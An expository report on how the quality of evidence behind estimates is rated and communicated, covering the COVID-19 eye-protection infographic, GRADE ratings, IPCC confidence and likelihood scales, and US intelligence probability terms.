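# Stating the quality of the evidence behind an estimate: indirect uncertainty and how people respond to it

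## An estimate, its margin of error and the evidence behind it

An estimate can be uncertain in two ways. The number may be off by some margin, which statisticians can often calculate and report as a range. The evidence behind the number may also be weak, because the studies were few, badly designed or about slightly different people. Researchers who study risk communication call the first direct uncertainty and the second indirect uncertainty. Medical reviewers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts usually state the second kind in a short rating, such as "quality of evidence: low", and psychologists have recently begun to test how readers respond to such ratings.

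In June 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* published an infographic on three ways of avoiding COVID-19. For eye protection, such as goggles or a face shield, it put the chance of infection or transmission at 16.0% without and 5.5% with. Next to the percentages was a rating, "low", for the certainty of the evidence, and a footnote explained that the true effect could differ substantially from the estimate. (The Spanish version, Chu, Akl and Duda (2020), *¿Qué protege contra la infección o transmisión del COVID-19?*, has *calidad*, "quality", where the English has "certainty". Medical bodies use both words for the same thing.)

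The figures came from a systematic review, which searches for every relevant study and pools the results. *Physical distancing, face masks, and eye protection to prevent person-to-person transmission* (Chu, Akl and colleagues, 2020) combined 13 studies covering 3,713 people and found that those with eye protection became infected about a third as often as those without, a relative risk of 0.34. Multiplying an assumed risk of 16% by that ratio gives roughly the 5.5% shown in the infographic, which left out the review's range of 3.6% to 8.5%. None of the 13 studies was a randomised trial. Twelve were about SARS or MERS, earlier diseases caused by viruses of the same family, and only one was about COVID-19.

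### What the range leaves out

The 3.6% to 8.5% is a 95% confidence interval, the commonest form of margin of error. It answers a narrow question: if researchers repeated the work on a fresh draw of people, how far would the answer move through luck alone? For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* answer yes, the textbook margin is

± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and intervals of this kind contain the true value in about 95 repetitions out of 100, so long as nothing else has gone wrong. The formula has no term for anything else going wrong. Its only inputs are a proportion and a head count.

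Even this limited information often doesn't reach the public. In January 2018 the BBC reported that UK unemployment had fallen by 3,000, to 1.44 million. The figure came from a survey of around 100,000 people. An article on Scientific American's former blog network pointed out that the margin of error was 77,000 either way, so unemployment could have fallen by 80,000 or risen by 74,000.

The eye-protection estimate has other kinds of problems that its interval does not reflect. Most of the studies in the review covered several precautions at once, and people who wore goggles may well have worn better masks too. The pooled figure is not adjusted for this, although two studies that did adjust for such differences, with 701 people in total, gave similar results. People who fell ill may also remember their precautions differently from people who stayed well (recall bias). Studies that found no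 effect may have gone unpublished, though the reviewers looked for signs of this and found no strong ones. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval, possibly around the wrong number, without fixing any of these problems. Chu and colleagues thought the direction of the effect was probably highly certain but were cautious about its exact size.

Later research shows how much that caution was needed. In the first months of 2022, Fretheim, Elgersma and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Norway, reported in *Effect of Wearing Glasses on Risk of Infection With SARS-CoV-2* (2022). They asked half of 3,717 people to wear glasses, including sunglasses, when close to others in public. COVID-19 cases were registered for 3.7% of that group and 3.5% of the other. *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a review from the medical evidence organisation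 Cochrane, gives the relative risk as 1.10, with a range from 0.75 to 1.50. That range does not overlap with the 2020 review's range for the same ratio, 0.22 to 0.52.

The two results may both be right, since wearing sunglasses on a tram is different from wearing a face shield on a ward. But most people who saw the infographic were not on a ward, and a margin of error cannot express a mismatch between the people in the studies and the people reading about them. The question remains open. Byambasuren, Beller and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of eye protection on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, searched the literature again, found five observational studies of health workers, and described the real-world effect as uncertain. Later, the Norwegian participants who wore glasses reported fewer respiratory infections, and an observational study, *Eyeglasses and risk of COVID-19 transmission*, found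 lower odds of infection among people who always wear them.

### The 2019 framework

Most later work uses the distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty as set out in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues. Their review first separates uncertainty about facts, numbers and science. Facts are things somebody could in principle check, such as whether the number of homicides rose last year. Numbers are quantities, such as how many tigers live in India or how much the economy grew. Science covers hypotheses and models of how the world works, such as whether a substance causes cancer.

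A covered coin can illustrate uncertainty about a fact, a number and a model. Whether the coin shows heads is a fact, and a probability of ½, if correct, fully expresses the uncertainty about it. But ½ may be the wrong number. A coin tossed from heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time. The model of a fair coin may also be wrong, because a trickster may have supplied a coin with two heads. Calculating the chance of heads can't settle how much to worry about that possibility.

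That last worry leads to the framework's second question, the level of the uncertainty. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the knowledge on which any claim about it rests. Van der Bles and colleagues use a criminal trial to separate the two. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds of guilt after a piece of forensic evidence as

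P(guilty | evidence) / P(innocent | evidence) = [ P(evidence | guilty) / P(evidence | innocent) ] × [ P(guilty) / P(innocent) ]

The left side expresses direct uncertainty in absolute terms. The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, expresses it in relative terms, as how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent. For a DNA match, this ratio may be 10 million. Indirect uncertainty is about how far to trust that figure, which depends on the size and quality of the DNA database and on whether somebody contaminated the sample.

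Direct uncertainty can take many forms, and the framework arranges them on a scale of nine, from the most precise to none at all.

| Expression of direct uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Full probability distribution | Eye colour of the skeleton under a Leicester car park, now identified as Richard III: 96% blue |
| 2. Summary of a distribution | 601,027 violent deaths in Iraq up to June 2006, 95% interval 426,369 to 793,663 |
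| 3. Range, rounded figure or order of magnitude | 1,945 to 2,491 tigers in India in 2014 |
| 4. Category with a set meaning | Sea-level rise has "likely" sped up, where "likely" means 66% to 100% |
| 5. Qualifying words | A dodo "probably" weighed 10.5 to 17.5 kg |
| 6. List of possibilities | Either an impact or volcanoes killed the dinosaurs |
| 7. Bare admission of uncertainty | A judge "cannot be sure" when a witness learned of an arrest warrant |
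| 8. No mention | 1.44 million people are unemployed |
| 9. Denial | "There is no doubt" that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction (Dick Cheney, August 2002) |

Indirect uncertainty has no comparable scale. Communicators list caveats or summarise them as a grade from low to high, and the grading systems of medicine and climate science are the most developed. Direct and indirect uncertainty can vary independently. One Cochrane review of immunotherapy after lung-cancer treatment estimated a 6% reduction in the risk of dying, with an interval running from a 17% reduction to a 6% increase. It rated the evidence high quality, even though the drugs may do nothing. By contrast, the eye-protection figure is a large effect based on poor evidence.

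### What indirect uncertainty is not

Indirect uncertainty is only one kind of ignorance. Most people will say "50–50" of a coin in the air and, more reluctantly, of a coin that has landed under somebody's hand. The first answer concerns chance (aleatory uncertainty) and the second concerns lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Weak evidence is always a matter of knowledge, but a large and careful survey also leaves some ignorance, which its margin of error states directly. A forecast can involve both chance and lack of knowledge, and both direct and indirect uncertainty. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 25% chance of rain. The 25% is the direct part, and the indirect part is how good the weather model is, given that it may miss important data or make false assumptions.

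Terms for these kinds of uncertainty vary. Padilla and colleagues list "error", "risk", "first-order" and "epistemic" as names for uncertainty that modellers can quantify, and "ambiguity", "second-order" and "ontological" for uncertainty they cannot. Elsewhere, "epistemic" means any lack of knowledge, quantified or not. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) uses "quantitative uncertainty" and "qualitative confidence". Sorting uncertainty by whether it has a number is convenient for chart designers, but it does not quite match the 2019 distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty. "Roughly 2,000 tigers" involves no calculation but still expresses direct uncertainty, because it is about the tigers, whereas a judgement that the tiger count was sloppy is indirect, because it is about the count.

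Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence behind a figure, not the reputation of whoever publishes it. In the same infographic, the same reviewers rated the evidence for keeping a metre's distance "moderate" and the evidence for eye protection "low". Readers have the same reason to trust the journal on both, so its reputation can't explain the difference. The two can be confused because a source's credibility sometimes affects the quality of the evidence. When a court weighs testimony, the witness's honesty affects the quality of what the court knows, so the framework counts it as indirect uncertainty. The honesty of a newspaper reporting the trial doesn't affect the court's evidence.

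Verbal hedges are harder to sort into direct and indirect uncertainty. Words like "about" and "probably" normally express direct uncertainty, and rank fifth on the scale of nine. In Chu and colleagues' table of findings, however, distancing "probably results in" a large reduction in infection while eye protection "might result in" one, and a standard formula sets this wording according to the evidence rating. A reader who doesn't know the formula will think "might" describes the effect of eye protection, when it describes the quality of the evidence.

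### Hard cases

When an interval is wide only because the sample was small, the uncertainty is direct, and the width of the interval shows how large it is. The Cochrane verdict on the Norwegian glasses trial separates direct from indirect uncertainty, giving both the wide interval and the high risk of bias as reasons why the trial supports no policy conclusion. In the framework's DNA example, however, a small database counts as a source of indirect uncertainty. The difference seems to be whether the calculation already accounts for the small size, as the trial's interval did. A likelihood ratio of 10 million printed without a range does not reflect the size of the database, so that doubt has to be stated separately.

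Experts may disagree about the number. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some intelligence officers put the chance that he was there at 30% or 40% and others at 80% or 90%. After hearing them, Barack Obama called it "basically 50–50". The spread of opinions is direct uncertainty about a fact, which van der Bles and colleagues classify as a list of possibilities. The reasons the officers disagreed are a matter of indirect uncertainty, and an average hides them. Ten analysts who all say 50% have the same average as five who say 15% and five who say 85%, but the second group's disagreement would need explaining.

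Different methods can also give different ranges for the same quantity. The Iraqi death toll in the table has an interval from 426,369 to 793,663, but another survey estimated 151,000 violent deaths, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. Each range expresses direct uncertainty. The gap between them is evidence that at least one survey had a source of error that its range did not include, and a reader who saw only one survey would have no way of knowing this. When the estimates come from competing models instead of surveys, analysts can sometimes give each model a weight and publish a single, wider range. The disagreement then becomes part of the direct uncertainty, and the remaining indirect uncertainty is the suspicion that every model in the set leaves out the same thing.

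The clearest case for keeping the levels separate is a precise figure from a badly biased survey. Between May and September 2021 two surveys estimated how many Indian adults had received a first vaccine dose. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the larger had a median of 25,000 respondents and overstated the official count by 37 percentage points on average; the smaller had 2,700 and overstated it by 14. By the textbook formula their margins of error would be at most about 0.6 and 1.9 points. The arithmetic behind this is short. The expected squared error of a survey is

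bias² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

and a larger *n* shrinks only the second term. The American surveys behaved likewise: up to May 2021, by the figures in *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology*, the two biggest overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 and 17 points and a much smaller one by 5. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) has a name for the effect on the reader, an "illusion of accuracy".

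Official statisticians already make this distinction. They compute sampling error and report it as a margin, but they mention people who refuse to answer, or answer wrongly, only as caveats in the notes. A caveat can become part of an interval when someone finds a way to compute its effect. For example, if a fifth of a sample never replies and half of the rest say yes, the true share in the sample must lie between 40% (if every non-respondent would have said no) and 60% (if every one would have said yes). The economist Charles Manski has argued for publishing intervals on this principle. In medicine, Turner and colleagues have asked experts to judge how far off each flawed study's result might be, and have widened the pooled interval accordingly. This makes indirect uncertainty direct, but the interval then depends on the experts' numbers.

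No kind of doubt, then, seems to be indirect by nature. Indirect uncertainty is whatever the analyst has left out of the number, and two analysts with the same studies may leave out different things. Readers can be misled when a publisher combines direct and indirect uncertainty without saying so. The International Agency for Research on Cancer combines the quality of studies and the strength of their findings into classes such as "probably carcinogenic to humans". This sounds like a probability, but it has no numerical meaning and is mostly a rating of the evidence. Processed meat and cigarettes share the top class because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally convincing, and many people have wrongly concluded that bacon is as dangerous as smoking.

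### How a survey experiment measures the effect of a label

Most experiments on whether readers understand statements of evidence quality are randomised survey experiments. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) ran a typical one, reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*. They recruited 949 American adults through a commercial panel, with quotas to match the population on age and sex, and showed each a version of the *Lancet* infographic. Software randomly assigned 466 people to see the evidence rated "low" and 483 to see it rated "high", with the same percentages in every version. Nobody knew which group they were in, and everyone then answered the same questions.

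Random assignment allows a conclusion about cause because it spreads cautious, well-educated and suspicious people across the groups in roughly equal numbers, so a difference in average answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the label. It does not make the participants representative of the country, and quotas do so only in part. Participants also answered a minute after one look at a picture, and people may act differently in a crowded shop.

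Most of the questions use 7-point ratings. Schneider and colleagues asked people how trustworthy they found the infographic's information about eye protection, from 1 (not trustworthy at all) to 7 (very trustworthy). They also asked how accurate and how reliable people found it, and combined the three answers into one score for trust in the figure. Single questions measured how effective people thought eye protection was and how likely they were to wear it.

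A difference between two averages on such a scale means little by itself, because half a point is a lot if everyone answers 4 or 5 and not much if answers run all over the scale. Cohen's d corrects for this:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures the spread of individual answers. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In the experiment just described the "low" group averaged 4.11 on trust in the figure and the "high" group 4.74, a gap of 0.62 before rounding. The published d is 0.39, so the spread must have been about 1.6 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person picked at random from the "high" group would give a higher score than one from the "low" group about 61 times in 100, against 50 if the label made no difference.

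## How medical reviews and climate reports rate their evidence

The "low" rating beside the eye-protection figures came from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), the scheme most medical reviewers now use to rate evidence. Doctors and research methodologists started the project in 2000, when medical organisations were rating the same studies with competing systems of letters, numerals and stars. Climate scientists have their own scheme, written for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A wide margin of error can lower a GRADE rating, whereas climate authors report probability on a separate scale.

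### How reviewers reach a GRADE rating

Reviewers give one rating to all the evidence on each outcome. They can rate the same trials "high" for deaths and "low" for quality of life, because hospitals record nearly every death while many patients never return a questionnaire.

Study design sets the starting level, which is "high" for randomised trials. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what people chose to do, start at "low" because people who choose to wear goggles may differ from people who don't in ways that nobody measured. Since about 2019, reviewers have also been able to start observational studies at "high" if they check each one against a detailed list of possible biases, using a tool called ROBINS-I, and subtract levels for the biases they find. Confounding like that in the goggles example usually lowers the rating by two levels, so the evidence still tends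 to end up at "low".

Reviewers then look for five faults, each of which can lower the evidence's rating by one level, or by two if the fault is very serious. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for climate scientists on other fields' methods, lists them as risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they had or dropping out in large numbers. Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain and the reviewers can't find the reason. Indirectness means that the evidence concerns different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question, as when a trial measures blood pressure and the question is about strokes. Imprecision means that the range around the estimate is wide enough to include values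 that would lead to different decisions. Reviewers suspect publication bias when unfavourable studies seem to be missing.

Three things can raise a rating, and in practice they matter mostly for observational studies. The first is a large effect. By convention, a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. No randomised trial has tested insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, which used to kill nearly every patient, and none is needed because the effect is so large. The second is a dose-response pattern, such as bleeding that becomes more common as patients' blood gets thinner. The third is confounding that would reduce the observed effect. For example, if for-profit hospitals have higher death rates even though their patients are healthier on arrival, the true difference is probably larger than the observed one.

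The result is one of four levels.

| GRADE level | What reviewers mean by it |
|---|---|
| High | They are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

A rating is roughly its starting value of 4 or 2, minus the levels lost, plus the levels gained, kept between 1 and 4. GRADE's developers warn against applying this formula mechanically, since two half-serious faults may together justify lowering the rating by one level.

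The definitions in the table replaced an earlier set, under which evidence was high quality if further research was very unlikely to change reviewers' confidence in the estimate, and low quality if further research was very likely to change it. Those ratings required a prediction about future studies, which for some questions nobody will ever run. The later definitions concern how close the estimate is to the truth, so they apply even when no more research will be done.

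Reviewers first called the rating "quality of evidence", but during the 2010s GRADE's developers came to prefer "certainty of evidence". The old term could lead people to think of the quality of individual studies. A set of excellent trials can still earn a low rating if the trials are small or enrolled the wrong patients, and the researchers who ran them disliked seeing "low quality" next to their work. "Certainty" has a drawback too, since readers could easily mistake "low certainty" for a comment on the margin of error. The experiments described later in this report mostly use "quality".

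### Grading the eye-protection studies

Chu and colleagues explained their ratings in notes to their table of findings, so readers can retrace their reasoning. Because the eye-protection studies were all observational, the evidence started at "low", and one serious fault would have lowered it to "very low". A stricter reviewer might have called the SARS and MERS studies indirect, and the lack of adjustment for other precautions is a risk of bias. Imprecision was less of a concern because the whole range for the risk of infection with eye protection lies far below the risk assumed without it.

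The reviewers did not lower the rating. The effect was large by GRADE's conventions, with a relative risk of 0.34, and they reasoned that its size reduced the concern about bias. They noted that an effect this large could also have justified raising the rating one level, to "moderate", but conservatively chose not to.

For physical distancing, the reviewers did raise the rating one level, to "moderate". That evidence was also observational, but the effect was even larger, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.18 and an estimated fall in infections from 12.8% to 2.6%. The effect also grew with each further metre, a dose-response pattern. So the infographic's "low" and "moderate" ratings both describe observational studies, mostly of the same diseases, and they differ because of how large the effects looked and how much the reviewers were willing to infer from that.

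The Norwegian glasses trial, which later gave some support to the caution about eye protection, would start at "high" because it was randomised. Its wide interval and high risk of bias would then be reasons to lower the rating.

### What "imprecision" and "indirectness" do to the grade

Most of the five faults concern indirect uncertainty. Imprecision is different because reviewers judge it mainly from the confidence interval, which expresses direct uncertainty. A GRADE rating therefore combines the two levels of uncertainty that van der Bles and colleagues separated.

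Combining different problems into one rating loses information. Suppose one treatment is rated "moderate" because its only trial was small, and another is rated "moderate" because its large trials did not hide which patients got the drug. Enrolling more patients could raise the first rating but not the second, because a bigger trial of the same design would have the same bias. A reader has to find the footnote to learn which problem led to the rating.

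Readers who see both the interval and the label may also count imprecision twice, once from the width of the interval and again from the word "low". But many summaries leave out the interval, as the *Lancet* infographic did, and then the label is the only warning of imprecision.

An interval that includes both benefit and harm doesn't automatically lower the rating. Cochrane's reviewers rated the immunotherapy evidence high despite such an interval, presumably because they judged it narrow enough to rule out any benefit or harm big enough to change a decision.

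GRADE's term "indirectness" is also easy to confuse with indirect uncertainty, but it covers only one part of it, the mismatch between the question and the studies. Even a study with no indirectness, done on exactly the right people, can be biased and so have a lot of indirect uncertainty.

### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The IPCC publishes assessments about every seven years. Volunteer scientists write them in three working groups, which cover the physical climate, its impacts, and ways of cutting emissions. Governments then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists draw on satellite records, physical theory, computer models, economics and anthropology, and a rating scheme that starts with whether a study was a randomised trial would be of little use for most of this evidence.

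The IPCC's early rating systems merged probability and evidence. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts that guidance from 2000 defined confidence levels by probability, with "very low" meaning 0% to 5% and "medium" meaning 33% to 67%. The 2007 assessment still attached odds to confidence levels, such as 8 chances in 10. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) separated confidence from probability, telling authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

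Under the 2010 note, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. In *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties*, Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011) explain that agreement means consensus across the scientific community, not consistency among results. Weak studies can have consistent results without producing a consensus.

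Authors then combine evidence and agreement into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both, but Mastrandrea and colleagues deliberately gave no formula, so two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement low, authors should report only those ratings, without a confidence level.

Last, if the evidence allows it, authors may express the finding as a probability using the note's likelihood scale, a fixed set of terms.

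| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so whatever is very likely is also likely, and the note describes their boundaries as fuzzy. Authors who know the probability more precisely should give the number or the whole distribution. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because the phrase means that the outcome has a roughly even chance. A team with no basis for any probability should describe its evidence and agreement instead.

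The note says that authors should have high or very high confidence before they state a likelihood, and that they then need not mention the confidence level. A "very likely" with no confidence level in an IPCC report is therefore meant to imply at least high confidence. However, in their 2011 article, Mastrandrea and colleagues allow a probability at lower confidence if it would tell readers more, provided the confidence level is printed with it. The note is also less strict about ranges of values, to which authors should assign a probability "when possible". Climate authors therefore rate confidence and likelihood on separate scales, but whether they use the likelihood scale depends partly on their confidence.

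### One finding with both ratings

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a large system of ocean currents, carries warm water north and helps keep Europe mild. The IPCC judges with high confidence that an abrupt transition or collapse of these currents this century is very unlikely under the emission scenarios considered. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues used the IPCC's sentence in a survey, reported in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022).

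"Very unlikely" means a chance of 10% or less. Someone planning European farming or sea defences needs that number to decide how much weight to give collapse relative to other dangers. Because the consequences would be enormous, the difference between 1% and 10% matters a great deal. "High confidence" is a judgement about the studies and models behind the 10%. It suggests that the figure rests on solid, widely accepted work and that one more model is unlikely to overturn it.

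Later reports show why it helps to give both a probability and a confidence rating. The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean again called a collapse this century very unlikely, but with medium confidence. Confidence in the evidence had fallen since the earlier report, although the probability was the same. Readers would have missed this change if the report had printed only "very unlikely". In 2021 the Sixth Assessment gave no probability and expressed medium confidence that an abrupt collapse would not happen before 2100. Most climate models leave out meltwater from Greenland's ice, and they may make the currents look more stable than they are.

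Kause and colleagues also quote a finding with a lower confidence level than the note usually requires. Average surface temperature over 2016–2035 was judged very unlikely, with medium confidence, to exceed the 1850–1900 average by more than 1.5 °C. Readers can tell from the printed confidence level that the 10% upper limit on this probability is less certain than usual. That caution seems justified because 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5 °C, though the finding concerns a 20-year average and nine years remain.

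### How authors use the scales

Authors have not applied the scheme evenly. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, counted the rating terms in three special reports, on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and ice, and interviewed 14 people who had written them or trained their writers. Confidence terms made up 79% of the ratings in the first report's policy summary, 94% in the second's and 98.5% in the third's. Likelihood terms were much less common, and whether a finding carried a probability depended partly on who wrote it up. In the chapters of the 1.5 °C report, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, where 42% of the report's physical-science authors worked.

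The counts also show that the chapters contained many statements with limited evidence or low confidence, but these nearly disappeared from the policy summaries. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew, not what they didn't. Under the 2010 note, authors should also reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. Leaving them out may be sensible editing, but a policymaker who reads only the summary will get the impression that climate science has few weak spots.

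The interviewed authors disagreed more fundamentally about what the scales mean. One treated them as interchangeable, with "very confident" and "very likely" expressing about the same trust in a finding. Most saw them as different, because a model produces the likelihood and scientists then judge how much to trust the model. Suppose 95% of model runs show a glacier losing half its ice. On the majority view, the authors could call that loss "very likely" but report only medium confidence because the models are crude. On the minority view, they should express that doubt by weakening "very likely" to "likely". One team working on glaciers downgraded its rating to medium confidence because the models were simple, but a member admitted that the team had not done so consistently.

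Janzwood also found more ordinary causes. Authors worked evenings and weekends, sometimes added the ratings after writing the text, and occasionally used "likely" in its everyday sense by mistake. Only two of the interviewees had worked on a physical-science report, so the study provides little evidence about the group that uses probabilities most.

In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports; 346 people opened the questionnaire, though many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said they "always" or "very frequently" followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 69% of earth scientists, 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The gap between physical scientists and engineers is less certain than the percentages make it look, because it compares 13 of 16 people with 13 of 26. Some social scientists objected to the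 scheme itself, including one who asked what the likelihood would be that mainstream neoclassical economics is right about things.

The survey also tested how well scientists separate confidence from likelihood. Kause and colleagues showed them "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high or medium confidence, and asked what probability range each phrase implied. The confidence level should make no difference, because "likely" means 66% to 100% either way. But the ranges were about 3 percentage points wider with medium confidence, and their ends moved towards 50%. Half of the ranges given for "likely" lay inside the official range with high confidence, compared with 18% with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the shares were 42% and 20%.

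These respondents had contributed to IPCC reports, and if they let a statement about evidence change the probability, ordinary readers are unlikely to do better. Research with the public has mostly studied the likelihood words. Kause and colleagues cite studies in which people in many countries translated these words into numbers, and conclude that the meanings will be hard to standardise unless the percentages appear next to the words. They also cite work suggesting that adding a confidence level can change how probable an event seems. There appear to be few experiments on what people think "medium confidence" means by itself. Psychologists have tested medical labels more directly, and a later section describes how readers interpret them.

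### Ratings at the negotiating table

Because governments approve the summaries, a rating can become a bargaining point. In *Uncertainty* (2022), Jessica O'Reilly, an anthropologist who studies the IPCC, describes this happening at the approval meeting for the 2021 physical-science report. Saudi delegates objected to "unequivocally" in the finding on human influence. In another sentence, they preferred "main" to "dominant" because "dominant" was not part of the official vocabulary. German delegates pushed in the opposite direction, asking why some findings carried a rating when the authors could have stated them as fact. The 2010 note allows plain statements of fact where the evidence is overwhelming, and the authors had defended "unequivocally" on that ground.

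O'Reilly's second complaint is that a finding needs a rating to become a "key finding", but some research is hard to rate, such as a close study of how a single village copes with drought. She worries that the scheme pushes such work out of the summaries while making what remains seem complete. This criticism also applies to GRADE, whose starting levels favour questions that a trial can settle. It would hold even if authors applied the ratings perfectly, because it concerns what the ratings leave out.

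### Proposals for change and the Seventh Assessment

Several researchers have proposed changes to the climate scheme. According to Janzwood, Mach and colleagues proposed in 2017 to replace the confidence scale with five levels of "scientific understanding". Helgeson and colleagues proposed in 2018 to attach confidence to the probability range itself, with more confidence in wider ranges. The same evidence could then support both "0% to 10%, medium confidence" and "0% to 30%, high confidence", and authors would choose the pair that suited the decision. Janzwood preferred to keep the scales and clarify the rules, so that a likelihood describes the result of a particular analysis and a separate confidence statement gives the authors' view of the finding.

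The most recent proposal borrows from medicine. Miersch and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, argue that confidence statements often come from expert judgement that nobody else could repeat. Under their framework for quantitative studies of policies already in force, such as carbon taxes, authors would derive the confidence level from systematic reviews and record how they did so. Where no such review exists, the paper offers intermediate steps. *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, a conference abstract, describes a similar framework that its developers tested and refined with IPCC authors.

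This should make ratings easier to check, but neither proposal includes a test of whether it would make them more accurate. There is also a practical obstacle. The IPCC's background paper notes that about as many new climate studies now appear each year as the first four assessments covered together, and that traditional literature reviews, which have no fixed method for finding or judging studies, remain the usual way of summarizing observational and policy research.

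The Seventh Assessment, which is under way, appears to be using the 2010 note for now, as the Sixth did. The background paper for a February 2026 workshop cites the note as the basis for confidence statements, and the IPCC does not seem to have issued a successor. The February meetings would guide the new report's authors, and one aim was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty (IPCC, 2026). Any change would have to come quickly for the physical scientists, whose first draft was open to expert reviewers from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

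### What each scheme merges

GRADE and the IPCC guidance answer the same need with different groupings.

| | GRADE | IPCC guidance of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the rating | Evidence on one outcome | One finding, often with several kinds of evidence behind it |
| Starting point | Study design | Authors' judgement of evidence and agreement |
| Margin of error | A wide one can lower the grade | Reported separately, as a range or likelihood |
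| Size of the effect | A large one can raise the grade | No set role |
| Disagreement | Conflicting results can lower the grade | Conflicting results weaken "evidence"; divided scientists weaken "agreement" |
| Scale | Four levels | Five levels of confidence, seven main likelihood terms |

The medical rating includes part of the margin of error and sometimes the size of the effect, so a "moderate" may already reflect both the range and the percentages printed next to it. However, reviewers have to state the reason for each downgrade, so readers can see where they disagree. Climate reports keep probability out of the confidence level, so the two can change independently, as they did for the Atlantic currents. But the confidence level combines evidence with agreement, and one of the scientists in Kause and colleagues' survey refused to use confidence levels for this reason. A "medium" may mean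 that the evidence is limited or that good studies have left experts divided. A government might want to pay for more research in the first case and wait for experts to resolve their disagreement in the second.

In the climate scheme, a likelihood stated without a confidence level implies high confidence, but only readers who know this rule will understand that. A GRADE table of findings, by contrast, shows a rating beside every estimate. Intelligence analysts, the subject of the next section, also separate probability from confidence, and have had their own trouble explaining the difference.

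The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that summarises research for schools, rates evidence with padlocks, which suit readers who have no time to learn rules. Its online toolkit gives each teaching approach an estimated gain in months of progress, a cost in pound signs and up to five padlocks for the strength of the evidence. The number of padlocks depends largely on how many suitable studies exist, with deductions for problems such as widely varying results. A head teacher can compare two approaches quickly, but the estimated gain is a single figure with no range, so the padlocks are the only indication of how uncertain it is.

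## Probability and confidence in intelligence forecasts

American intelligence analysts, like climate scientists, rate the probability of a claim and their confidence in it on separate scales. Their rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI first issued the directive in 2007, revised it in January 2015 and approved it again in June 2023, according to the agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*. The amendments since 2015 concern staff training and the office that hears analysts' complaints, not the rules on uncertainty.

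A report might call a coup "unlikely" in one sentence and add in the next that the analysts have "moderate confidence" in this judgment. Analysts must choose the probability term from one of two sets.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
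| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges meet at their edges but don't overlap as the IPCC's do, and the same words can stand for different numbers. "Very likely" starts at 80% for an intelligence analyst and at 90% for an IPCC author. Readers who see only the words often miss the official meaning. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 volunteers, just over half of them Australian, sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The answers agreed with the official ranges by 32% on average when readers saw only the words, and by 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. A link to the full table or a pop-up helped much less.

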